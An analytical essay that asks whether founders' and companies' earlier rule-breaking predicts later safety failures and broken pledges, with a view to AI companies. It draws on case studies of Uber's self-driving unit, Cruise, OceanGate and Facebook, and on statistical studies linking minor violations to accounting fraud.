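In *Smart and Illicit*, the economists Levine and Rubinstein (2016) studied whether people who start businesses had broken more rules when they were young. They used an American survey that followed 12,686 people from 1979, when they were 15 to 22 years old, into middle age. In 1980 the participants answered questions about shoplifting, fighting, drug use, robbery and trouble with the police. Levine and Rubinstein combined 20 of the answers into an index, then compared the scores of people who later ran incorporated businesses with those of salaried workers. They counted only owners of incorporated businesses as entrepreneurs, because most other self-employed people work alone in trades such as carpentry or truck driving.

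The future owners were twice as likely as the salaried workers to report having taken something by force, and almost 40 percent more likely to report that police had stopped them. They scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on the full index, which is a small gap. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen future owner would outscore a randomly chosen salaried worker about 56 percent of the time.

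Rule-breaking was most closely linked to entrepreneurship in people who also did well on an aptitude test. In one example, Levine and Rubinstein compare an average person with someone at the 75th percentile for aptitude and a quarter of a standard deviation above average for illicit activity. The second person's odds of becoming an incorporated owner rather than an employee are 6.6 percent higher. An extra $100,000 of family income, roughly the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, was linked to odds more than 55 percent higher.

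These results make it plausible that founders as a group are a little readier than other people to break rules, but they are much weaker evidence about which founders will. They also don't show that breaking rules as a teenager makes anyone an entrepreneur. Participants reported on their own behavior, and some may have boasted or kept quiet. The typical incorporated business had only two employees when its owner began running it full time, so few of these people resemble the head of an AI company. Levine and Rubinstein measured what the owners earned, not whether they obeyed the law in business, which later studies of executives' personal records come closer to examining.

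### How founders' habits outlast them

Sociologists call it imprinting when an organization keeps features of its early years after the reasons for them have gone. A founder's early shortcuts can become routine this way, and hiring then reinforces them. Zuckerberg required all new engineers, including managers who wouldn't be writing code, to go through Bootcamp, a programme that taught Facebook's tools and approach to work. He wrote that he wanted people who were "willing and able" to do it.

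Bootcamp taught software engineering, but the same method can preserve any attitude the founder has. People who dislike a company's way of working tend not to apply, or they leave early, while someone who joins a startup because it ignores bureaucracy is unlikely to insist on a permit. Those who stay may take their agreement as proof that the approach is right.

Directors are supposed to keep founders in check, but founders can weaken that check by holding shares with extra votes. Suppose founders own 15 percent of a company's shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one. They then cast 64 percent of the votes (150 out of 235) and can replace directors who oppose them. Google's founders set up two classes of shares when the company went public, so that unhappy investors couldn't force them to change course. Barry and Pollman think this gave Google more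 freedom to pursue legally uncertain projects such as self-driving cars.

That freedom had limits. Google reorganized in 2015 after investors complained about its spending on speculative projects. Founder control can also help safety, because a founder who sincerely believes in an expensive pledge can keep it when ordinary shareholders would want to drop it. Voting control therefore makes the founder's own attitude matter more, so the founder's early compliance record should be more informative about a company the founder still controls.

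### The case for breaking rules

Some rules deserve to be broken, or at least have defenders with poor motives. When a law greatly benefits a small industry and harms everyone else a little, the industry will lobby hard to keep it while few other people object. Barry and Pollman give the example of New York, which raised its number of taxi licences from roughly 12,000 to 13,000 in about 75 years. The ride-hailing company Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years, which helped people in outer neighbourhoods where taxis were scarce. Licensing rules can be absurd in smaller trades too. Utah required nearly two years of school, at a cost of $16,000, before a person could braid hair for money.

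A founder who asks permission in such an industry is asking officials to side with an unknown company against a well-organized lobby. Once the service has launched, officials can see who uses it and what has gone wrong, instead of relying on the incumbents' predictions. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends lawbreaking by regulatory entrepreneurs partly on these grounds, as an overlooked source of democratic feedback. Makers of video recorders sold them before anyone knew whether taping television at home infringed copyright, rather than waiting for the film studios to agree, which might never have happened. The US Supreme Court eventually ruled in the makers' favour.

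Ripken (2024), in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, goes further and argues that a company can break a law as a matter of conscience, and that such dissent can be useful in a democracy. The political scientist Charles Murray urged companies to violate laws they considered "pointless, stupid or tyrannical". The Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not 'Civil Disobedience'* replies that Murray misunderstood civil disobedience and showed contempt for laws that elected legislatures had passed. Murray's proposal also has a practical problem, because a company is a poor judge of whether a rule is pointless when it stands to make money by breaking it.

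Good legal change doesn't always require breaking the law. Federal Express began lobbying for the deregulation of air cargo in 1976 and got it the following year, although it was lucky that its largest competitor changed sides. Tesla hired lobbyists and won the right to sell cars directly to customers in several states, after larger carmakers had failed to do so for decades. But its New Jersey victory applied only to makers of zero-emission cars that already held a licence there, which in effect meant only Tesla. Companies that attack a bad rule also often try to remove good ones. Uber, for example, pushed for lower insurance requirements and lighter background checks as well as more competition.

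Popularity is a reasonable test of a new taxi service, because the passengers are the main people affected and can judge it for themselves. It is a poor test when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Barry and Pollman imagine a town that relaxes its limits on water pollution to help a local company, while the dirty water flows to other cities. Popularity also fails as a test when customers can't see the danger. A chatbot's users can tell whether it is helpful, but not whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon.

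### When a mistake can't be undone

Facebook's way of working made sense for most of what it built, because its engineers could see a mistake quickly and reverse it. A team that releases ten flawed features and fixes them may well learn more than a team that spends the same months perfecting one. This argument doesn't hold if the first serious mistake can kill thousands of people, because nobody can undo those deaths.

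An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, yet serious accidents are rare. Researchers call carriers, nuclear power plants and similar operations high-reliability organizations. Their staff look for small failures and report them, and managers try not to punish honest mistakes, because people who fear punishment hide them. These organizations treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, whereas NASA's managers took the shuttle's safe returns as a sign that damage to its O-rings was acceptable.

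In an emergency, these organizations also let the people who know most make the decision, whatever their rank. A junior sailor who spots a hazard on a carrier's deck can stop a landing, whereas the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch needed their managers' agreement and didn't get it. These organizations also pay for spare staff, repeated training and time to investigate, much of which looks wasteful until something goes wrong.

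These organizations expect plans to fail and train people to improvise, so their safety doesn't come from obeying every rule. Excessive rules can make dangerous work less safe, since staff who think half the rules exist to protect management from blame may stop taking the rest seriously. A founder who complains about pointless procedures might therefore run a careful laboratory, provided someone has worked out which procedures matter and nobody skips those.

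Most startups would be foolish to adopt an aircraft carrier's safety procedures, because they would run out of money and a broken website doesn't justify the expense. But a company that grew by moving fast may later take on work where one error could be catastrophic. It could try to release ordinary features quickly while following strict procedures for dangerous models. However, the same leaders usually set both schedules, and the safety team will be asking for the kind of delay that everyone else in the company has learned to avoid. Facebook learned from years of minor bugs that moving too fast causes problems, but a company developing dangerous models may have to change its habits before it gets any comparable warning.

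## What happened when high-stakes technology companies treated rules as negotiable?

Uber, Cruise, OceanGate and Facebook treated important rules as negotiable, and each later hurt people or broke a promise to them. Earlier rule-bending best explains the later failure at OceanGate and Facebook, where the same leaders were in charge throughout. The connection is plausible but unproven at Uber, and Cruise had mostly sought permission before its crash.

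### Uber's missing permit and the Tempe crash

Uber's ride-hailing business usually opened in a new area without seeking approval first, according to Privacy International's *Secret Uber "Greyball" programme undermines regulators*. Where officials objected, Uber used a tool called Greyball to stop them from building a case. Greyball combined data from the Uber app with other clues to identify customers who were probably officials posing as passengers, and Uber then kept them from getting rides. The tool dates to as early as 2014 and Uber's legal team approved it, according to OODA Loop, which quotes the New York Times investigation that exposed it. Uber was therefore evading enforcement as a company, not openly challenging a law it considered bad. DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017) reported that Uber banned the use of Greyball against regulators only after the newspaper's investigation.

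In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told it to stop, and Uber refused. According to KQED, Uber argued that the cars did not meet the state's definition of autonomous vehicles because they still needed a person in the driver's seat. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars and, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016), invited Uber to apply for a permit.

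Avoiding delay, a common reason for startups to skip permits, doesn't explain well why Uber refused to get one for its autonomous cars in California. The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* suggested that Uber could be back on the road with a permit in 72 hours, and 20 other manufacturers were already testing under the state's rules. Uber may have objected to the requirement on principle, or wanted to avoid the reports on crashes and software failures that permit holders had to file. It sent the cars to Arizona, which required no application.

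Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had its own safety rules. Operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, were barred from using their phones and had to take drug tests. Cameras filmed the operators so managers could check on them. These were internal rules rather than promises to the public, so they are only indirect evidence about safety pledges.

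ATG enforced these rules poorly, as federal crash investigators found in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Managers rarely watched the videos, but the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. ATG's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. In autumn 2017, it also cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

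On the evening of 18 March 2018, an ATG car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time. As a result, it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. ATG's engineers hadn't programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although ATG trained its operators to watch for them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

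The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. But ATG had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The automatic braking installed by Volvo, the car's maker, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but ATG had switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

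The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They listed ATG's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and attributed these to its "inadequate safety culture". ATG had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no background in safety.

The link between Greyball and the Tempe crash is uncertain. The NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither Greyball nor the San Francisco tests. Greyball protected the ride-hailing business, while a separate division ran the test cars. Uber had also replaced its founder as chief executive before ATG removed the second operator. And some of the most dangerous decisions were legal. For example, switching off Volvo's braking system didn't violate any federal standard.

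The permit dispute may have contributed to the woman's death by leading Uber to move cars to Arizona, which hardly supervised them. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. But California didn't require a second operator either, so a permit there might not have saved her life.

### What Cruise didn't tell its regulators

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had a better record with regulators than Uber. It held a California testing permit in 2016 and later obtained permission to run cars with nobody inside. In August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, it agreed to the DMV's request to halve its San Francisco fleet. GM told investors that Cruise would expand only as fast as safety allowed, calling safety "the gating metric" for its growth.

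On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The car stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and then tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

The first news stories blamed Cruise's car for the whole accident, and the company's executives became preoccupied with proving that another driver had hit the pedestrian first. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". An engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and more than 100 employees knew this before the company met officials that day. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials, and published the findings (Cruise, 2024).

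Cruise's staff planned to play officials a 45-second video of the accident and let it "speak for itself". In the meetings with the mayor's office, the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Nobody asked about the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it. When the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials that afternoon, they immediately asked about the dragging. Cruise was still showing journalists a shorter clip that left it out.

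NHTSA required written reports to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports, and first described it in a written report a month after the accident. A bad internet connection can't explain these omissions. Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for the reports, with little supervision from its lawyers. One employee also told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned the company's plan for handling serious incidents because it was "too manually intensive".

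Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a more serious charge in a deferred prosecution agreement. The charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors will not pursue the case if Cruise meets the agreement's terms for three years.

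The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, though they rest on different evidence. Quinn Emanuel's best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which would be odd if it wanted to hide the dragging, but the criminal charge concerns Cruise's written report. Quinn Emanuel was also working for Cruise and GM and didn't interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The admission deserves more weight, although Cruise had a strong reason to settle the case.

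Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty, and offered to pay California's utilities regulator another $75,000. These penalties hurt Cruise far less than the California DMV's decision to suspend its driverless permit three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere, recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

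Cruise therefore fits poorly with the idea that small violations warn of large ones. NHTSA's order mentions four other crash reports that Cruise had to correct, but all four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, and the corrections became known only because of the big failure. Someone checking permits in 2022 would probably have trusted Cruise more than Uber. How openly a company reports its own minor accidents might have been a better test, if outsiders could have checked the reports against the videos.

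### OceanGate's refusal of outside checks

OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a small submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, refused to have Titan classed, a process in which an independent body checks a vessel's design, construction and upkeep. In 2019 the company argued publicly that bringing outsiders up to speed on each new idea would slow innovation. The US Coast Guard later described Titan as "undocumented, unregistered, non-certificated, [and] unclassed" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Titan sub implosion caused by absolutely bonkers "toxic workplace environment"*, 2025).

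Some of this exploited gaps in the law. OceanGate dived in international waters and called its customers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the stricter American rules for passenger vessels. The chair of the Coast Guard's investigation called for "clear options" for operators testing new designs outside the existing rules, according to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*. An independent body had certified another submersible to dive far deeper than the wreck of the Titanic, which weakens any defence that Rush had no suitable route to approval, although that submersible's hull was titanium rather than carbon fibre.

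OceanGate also promised in its marketing that Titan would meet or exceed the safety standards of DNV GL, one of the organizations that certify ships. In 2018, more than three dozen people from the submersible industry wrote to Rush to object that OceanGate apparently did not intend to let DNV GL check this.

OceanGate also resisted safety warnings from inside the company. In February 2018 its former director of marine operations complained to the federal workplace-safety agency that the company had fired him for raising concerns about the hull, and OceanGate sued him for alleged breach of confidentiality. The Coast Guard later found that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff and contractors from voicing safety concerns, CBS News reports. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, sailors on deck can stop a landing.

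Titan reached the Titanic several times, and its safe returns probably reassured Rush, as the shuttle's had reassured NASA. In July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced from a dive. Evidence at a 2024 Coast Guard hearing showed that readings from the hull's strain sensors changed after that dive, but OceanGate kept using the hull.

On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck, killing Rush and the four people with him. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of a two-year inquiry, with 17 recommendations. According to the BBC's summary, the main cause was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance. The Jerusalem Post reports that investigators also found Titan's window was rated for 650 metres, although the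 submersible repeatedly dived to about 3,800 metres.

The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that investigators repeatedly accused OceanGate of playing down, ignoring and falsifying safety information. The investigators thought Rush would probably have faced criminal charges had he survived, according to Michigan Public (2025).

The link between attitude and disaster is strong in the case of Titan. Stockton Rush rejected outside inspection, ran the company that punished internal critics, and decided when to dive, so nobody could stop him. He told an interviewer in 2021 that he had broken some rules to build Titan, with good engineering behind him. He doesn't seem to have been coldly trading other people's safety for money, because he was on board himself. A leader's sincerity, or even his willingness to share the danger, is therefore poor evidence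 that a product is safe.

OceanGate is a weaker example of small breaches growing into large ones, because it was always serious to take customers almost four kilometres down in an experimental hull that no independent body had approved.

### Facebook's privacy order and the WhatsApp promise

Facebook, now called Meta, harmed its users directly by breaking its privacy promises to them. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of misleading users. In 2009, for example, Facebook had made friend lists public without warning, even for people who had chosen to keep them private. It had also told users that they could limit information to friends, while apps those friends used could still collect it.

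Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement became a binding order in August 2012. The order banned false claims about privacy and required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. Outside assessors had to review Facebook's privacy practices every two years for 20 years. Unlike a voluntary pledge, the order could lead to fines if Facebook broke it.

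According to the government's July 2019 complaint, Facebook began breaking the order within months. In December 2012 it removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could collect their data, although the apps went on collecting it. In 2014 it announced that it would end the practice, but it gave existing apps another year and let some companies continue until 2018. The FTC also said that Facebook's response to developers who broke its data rules often depended on how much money they brought in.

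Facebook paid $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time, and again admitted no wrongdoing. The penalty was about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue and a third of its roughly $15 billion revenue growth in 2019. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left Facebook's advertising business intact. But the settlement did require Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, with possible criminal penalties if he lied. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of breaking the order again, which the company disputed.

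WhatsApp is the closest of these four cases to a company rewriting its own pledge. When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service in February 2014, co-founder Jan Koum assured users that nothing would change for them, and he soon added that the sale wouldn't weaken their privacy. In April an FTC official warned both companies in a letter that WhatsApp's privacy promises still applied after the sale, and reminded Facebook of the FTC order it was already under.

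In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other information with Facebook, partly to improve ad targeting. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising, but they could stop the sharing entirely only by leaving WhatsApp. The company changed its privacy terms openly rather than secretly breaking them, but users still lost most of the protection those terms had given them.

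Facebook had also told the European Commission, which was reviewing the purchase in 2014, that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found in 2017 that this had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known it. It fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information, though it said the information hadn't changed its decision to allow the purchase.

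An outsider who knew about the 2011 complaint had good reason to doubt the WhatsApp promise in 2014, which supports the idea that past conduct predicts broken pledges. But the companies' finances could have led the same outsider to that conclusion. Facebook had agreed to pay $19 billion for a service with about $10 million in annual revenue, and it made nearly all its own money from advertising. Koum made the promise, but Facebook would decide whether to keep it and stood to gain from breaking it. Even a buyer with a clean record would have been under pressure to use the data.

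### Rule-benders that improved and a rival that got permits

Uber's conduct after the Tempe crash is a good reason not to hold an old violation against a company permanently. Its self-driving unit, ATG, stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It restarted with two operators in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It left Volvo's automatic braking on, installed cameras that sounded an alert when an operator looked away, and set up a safety department independent of the engineers. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

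ATG also published a voluntary safety assessment in November 2018, which federal policy encouraged but didn't require. A year later, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. ATG was therefore ahead of most of its industry on this measure, and anyone judging the company only by its refusal to get a permit in 2016 would have predicted otherwise.

Uber made its reforms after a death, a state suspension and a federal investigation, so they show what strong outside pressure can do rather than how the company would have behaved without it. Uber also sold its self-driving division, ATG, before the reforms were complete. ATG expected to have its full safety-management system in place by 2024, but the sale to Aurora, another self-driving company, came at the end of 2020.

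Airbnb broke local rules for years without a disaster like Titan's. New York's attorney general reported in 2014 that 72 percent of the New York City homes used for private short-term rentals through Airbnb appeared to violate the law. People have died in homes booked on the site, including five who were shot at a Halloween party in California in 2019. Airbnb responded by banning "party houses", then banned parties in all its listings in 2020 and made that ban permanent in 2022, so in this case it tightened a safety rule over time.

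Airbnb's experience is only mild evidence that rule-bending is harmless. Most of its guests sleep in ordinary homes, where a company's carelessness is much less likely to kill anyone than in a submersible. Housing rules are also largely about rents, neighbours and hotels, so a company could ignore them and still take fire safety seriously. If rule-bending leads to disaster only when the product is dangerous, we can learn little from Airbnb about companies that make dangerous products.

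Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is the natural comparison for Uber. Google was among the first companies to receive a California testing permit, in 2014, and in 2018 Waymo received the state's first permit to test without anyone behind the wheel. By mid-2025 its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Getting permission evidently didn't stop Waymo from overtaking Uber, which no longer develops its own self-driving cars, but funding from Google's parent company allowed Waymo to be patient.

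Waymo's record isn't spotless either, and its permits don't prove that its cars are safe. Google was testing on California's roads by 2010, before the state had any law on self-driving cars. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries, and NHTSA began its own evaluation on 28 January 2026. An open investigation isn't a finding of fault, and a company that drives so many miles will have some accidents.

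### What famous failures can't show

Small breaches led most clearly to serious harm inside ATG. Managers seldom checked whether operators were following the phone rule, and half of those they caught breaking it kept their jobs. The company then removed the second person who might have noticed violations, and an operator watching television on her phone failed to prevent a death. NASA's tolerance of burned O-rings was similarly confined to one kind of problem. If that is typical, the violations closest to the danger will be the most informative, and a skipped internal test would be better evidence about a company's model testing than a missing building permit.

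OceanGate and Facebook suggest another explanation, in which a leader with too few checks applies the same attitude to rules everywhere. That could connect violations in different areas, but it depends on the same person staying in control. Uber changed its chief executive between the permit dispute and the crash, so the explanation fits Uber less well, unless habits from the former chief executive's tenure persisted.

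These cases don't show how often companies take either path. Suppose four rule-bending companies end in disaster. The disaster rate is 40 percent if ten companies bent the rules but only 1 percent if 400 did, and a reader would learn the same four stories in both cases. Even a 40 percent rate would link rule-bending to disaster only if it were higher than the base rate.

Failed companies are also investigated more closely than others, which exaggerates the difference between them. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 Cruise documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Few companies that avoid disaster face such a search, and many of them might also have an abandoned incident plan or an embarrassing message about regulators.

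The case of California's self-driving companies partly avoids this problem, because the permit dispute identified the whole group before anyone knew what would happen to them. In December 2016, 21 companies were testing in the state, and only Uber lacked a permit. One of Uber's test cars later became the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. If all 21 companies had been equally likely to have that crash, the chance of it being Uber's would have been about 5 percent.

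This is weaker evidence than it looks because the companies were so different. Some drove far more miles than others, and Uber was expanding its fleet quickly. Anyone making this calculation also already knows about the Tempe crash and has chosen the comparison because of it. Cruise, whose crash was the industry's other major scandal, was one of the 20 companies with permits. Only one company in the group bent the rules, so the result depends on a single crash.

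## Do small violations predict serious misconduct later?

Companies with more recorded violations are slightly more likely to get into serious trouble later, but most companies with poor records never face a fraud case. Large statistical studies avoid the main weakness of stories like OceanGate's because they include companies that broke rules and came to no harm. However, researchers can count only the violations that somebody caught.

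The serious misconduct in most of these studies is false accounting, which is relatively easy to trace because listed companies have to publish their accounts, and regulators and courts leave dated records when those accounts turn out to be wrong. False accounting is also a fair test of whether carelessness about one kind of rule carries over to another, since the people who fit guards to a factory's machines don't prepare its accounts.

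### Old violations and false accounts

The most direct test is Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal's *Profiling* (2017), which matched US federal enforcement records from 1994 to 2011 to listed companies and their subsidiaries. The records covered product safety, competition law, the treatment of workers and pollution. Companies had enforcement records against them in 22,885 firm-years, or 22 percent of the total (a firm-year is one company observed for one year).

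They then scored each company against others in its industry in each of the four areas, from zero for no violations to ten for the worst tenth, and added up the scores for a maximum of 40. They averaged these totals over five years so that one bad year counted for less than violations year after year. Using up to 57,920 firm-years, they tested whether the average predicted false accounts in the following year. They adjusted for size, age, profit, debt, growth, share-price volatility, the type of auditor and warning signs in the accounts.

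The table gives the yearly risk for a company with an average score, about 0.5 on the 40-point scale, and for one whose score was one standard deviation worse, about 2.2. The gap between these scores is small because most companies had clean records. A restatement is a formal correction of accounts that a company has already published. The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets.

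| Outcome | Average record | Worse record | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts that the company later restated | 12% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Restatement that lowered reported income | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| SEC enforcement over the accounts | 0.44% | 0.55% | 25% |
| Class action by shareholders | 0.9% | 1.0% | 11.1% |

The 25 percent rise in SEC enforcement is the most striking number, but it amounts to about one extra case in every 900 firm-years.

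The link held when Kedia and colleagues adjusted for how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on the share price, and for several measures of how well the board was run. Among 298 chief executives who had worked at more than one company, who was in charge made a difference, but the company's own record still predicted false accounts in six of eight versions of the test. An industry's record also mattered, and had a larger estimated effect than the company's own.

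Kedia and colleagues ran a stricter comparison, pairing each violator with a company in the same industry that had no violations but had looked equally likely to break rules. The link still held for restatements in general and for SEC enforcement, but not for the other two outcomes.

The score is also a rough measure. It gives trivial and serious violations the same weight, and its pollution part is based on emissions per dollar of sales rather than violations. Kedia and colleagues used emissions because the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't say what total amount of toxic emissions is unsafe. But a company can release a lot of chemicals legally, so lawful pollution can add up to 10 of the 40 possible points. It could account for the whole score of a company with no points in the other three areas.

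More recent data show the same pattern. Between 2000 and 2019, listed American companies that paid a penalty for a non-financial violation were 7.5 percentage points more likely than similar companies to restate their accounts in a later year. The average restatement rate was about 22 percent. In the year of the penalty, the difference was only 1.5 points. Environmental penalties predicted later restatements more strongly (8.1 points) than workplace-safety penalties did (5 points).

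I would put less weight on these figures than on the SEC cases, if only because many restatements correct honest mistakes.

The comparison also controlled for industry, profit, debt and age, but not company size, and large companies have more sites to inspect and more complicated accounts. Before any adjustment, the correlation between a penalty and a later restatement was 0.013, close to zero.

### What a 25 percent rise means

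Suppose, with invented round numbers, that 1 in 100 companies with ordinary records faces SEC enforcement. A 25 percent increase would make the rate 1.25 in 100 for companies with poor records. An investigator who examined 1,000 companies with poor records would find 12 or 13 cases, compared with 10 among 1,000 ordinary companies. More than 980 of the examinations of companies with poor records would find no case.

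If those are yearly risks and each year is independent, 11.8 percent of the companies with poor records would have faced a case after ten years, compared with 9.6 percent of the others, which is still a modest gap. A poor record can therefore help decide which companies to examine first, but it doesn't justify concluding that a company is dishonest.

The same relative rise would be more useful for predicting something common. If 40 in 100 ordinary companies broke a certain kind of promise, a 25 percent rise would mean that 50 in 100 companies with poor records did. But the 25 percent figure comes from accounting fraud and can't be assumed to hold for promises, so we need evidence on whether companies with poor compliance records keep their voluntary commitments.

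### Executives who cut corners in private

Some researchers have studied people instead of companies. In *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012) had licensed private investigators search the legal records of chief executives. The executives ran 109 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud and 109 companies with a similar estimated risk of fraud but no accusation.

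Before the frauds began, 20 percent of the chief executives at the fraud companies had a legal record, compared with 4.5 percent in the comparison group. The offences ranged from speeding tickets to drunk driving and domestic violence. Twelve chief executives at the fraud companies had serious offences on their records, and none in the comparison group did. Davidson and colleagues still found the pattern when they counted only speeding tickets.

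Their best evidence comes from 75 of the fraud companies, where they checked whether the chief executive and the chief financial officer had records. They then looked at which of the two the SEC had named as taking part in the fraud. An executive with a record was 42 percent more likely to be named. Since both people worked at the same company, differences between companies can't explain this.

Half the companies in the sample committed fraud, and a chief executive's record would be a less useful warning sign where fraud is rarer. If 100 of 10,000 companies committed fraud and the same percentages applied, 20 of the fraudulent companies would have a chief executive with a record, but so would about 446 of the honest ones. Only 4 percent of the chief executives with records would be running a fraudulent company, and someone who watched only them would miss 80 of the 100 frauds.

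Davidson and colleagues also tested whether these executives' habits spread to their staff, and found no sign of it. When the chief executive had a record, other insiders were no more likely to commit fraud, and honest accounting errors were no more common. Chief executives with expensive houses, cars and boats were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other insiders at their companies were, and honest errors there were more common.

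That fits poorly with the idea that a boss who breaks rules teaches everyone else to break them, and better with the idea that such a boss personally makes bad decisions. The boss's own decisions may be enough to break a safety pledge, because a chief executive can decide alone to release a model before its tests are finished.

Yost and Yu (2023), in *Corner-Cutters*, used the timing of charitable stock gifts to identify executives who bend rules for themselves. An American executive who gives company shares to charity can deduct their market value from taxable income, so the deduction is larger when the share price is high. Until 2023, executives could in some cases report such gifts more than a year after making them, which let them pick a favorable date in hindsight. Yost and Yu flagged executives who made at least 30 percent of their gifts on days when the share price was in the top 5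 percent for the year.

This group will include some honest executives flagged by chance, but such random errors should make a real link look weaker, not create a false one. Between 2000 and 2020, companies with a flagged executive among their top nine were 5.3 percentage points more likely to have a regulatory violation in a given year, about a third above the average rate. They had more violations in every area that Yost and Yu examined, from workplace safety to consumer protection.

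Yost and Yu then looked at the four years before and after a flagged executive joined or left. Violations rose after an arrival and fell after a departure, relative to those at similar companies, and the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand. This is about as close to a causal test as one can get on this subject, but it isn't an experiment, because boards choose whom to hire. A board that has decided to cut costs might hire an aggressive executive and reduce the safety budget in the same year, and violations would then rise no matter who got the job.

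Most of the violations concerned workplace safety and the environment, and companies with flagged executives spent less on safety and released more toxic chemicals. Yost and Yu give good evidence that a person's attitude to rules carries over from private life to business. They don't show that small breaches lead to serious ones, because most of the corporate violations they counted were ordinary.

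### Character or pressure

Raghunandan (2019), in *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?*, argues that the link between the two kinds of misconduct has more to do with financial pressure than with culture. He found that companies committing financial misconduct were also more likely to be breaking other laws at the time. But violations that saved money quickly, such as skipped maintenance or unpaid overtime, tended to happen in the same year as the financial misconduct, not in the years before or after. These companies seemed to break the law when they needed to hit a target, whereas a company with a rotten culture should do so all the time.

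Wage violations allow a sharper test because the US Department of Labor records when each one began and ended, while most agencies publish only the date of a penalty. Among large listed companies, wage violations were 13.7 percent more likely in years when profits only just met analysts' forecasts. They also rose at companies based in states where appeals courts made it harder to hold executives personally liable, and fell where courts made it easier. Culture alone would not explain why violations followed court rulings so closely.

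While a company was underpaying its workers undetected, its chance of financial misconduct in a given year or the next was about 2.2 percent, compared with about 4 percent for an average company. After the Department of Labor caught the underpayment, the chance rose to about 4.3 percent. These figures count only financial misconduct that someone later caught. The risk probably rose because underpaying workers had propped up profits, and companies that lost this source of money manipulated their accounts instead. If so, a small violation warns of a larger one because the pressure behind both is still there, and enforcement can push a company from one kind of misconduct to another.

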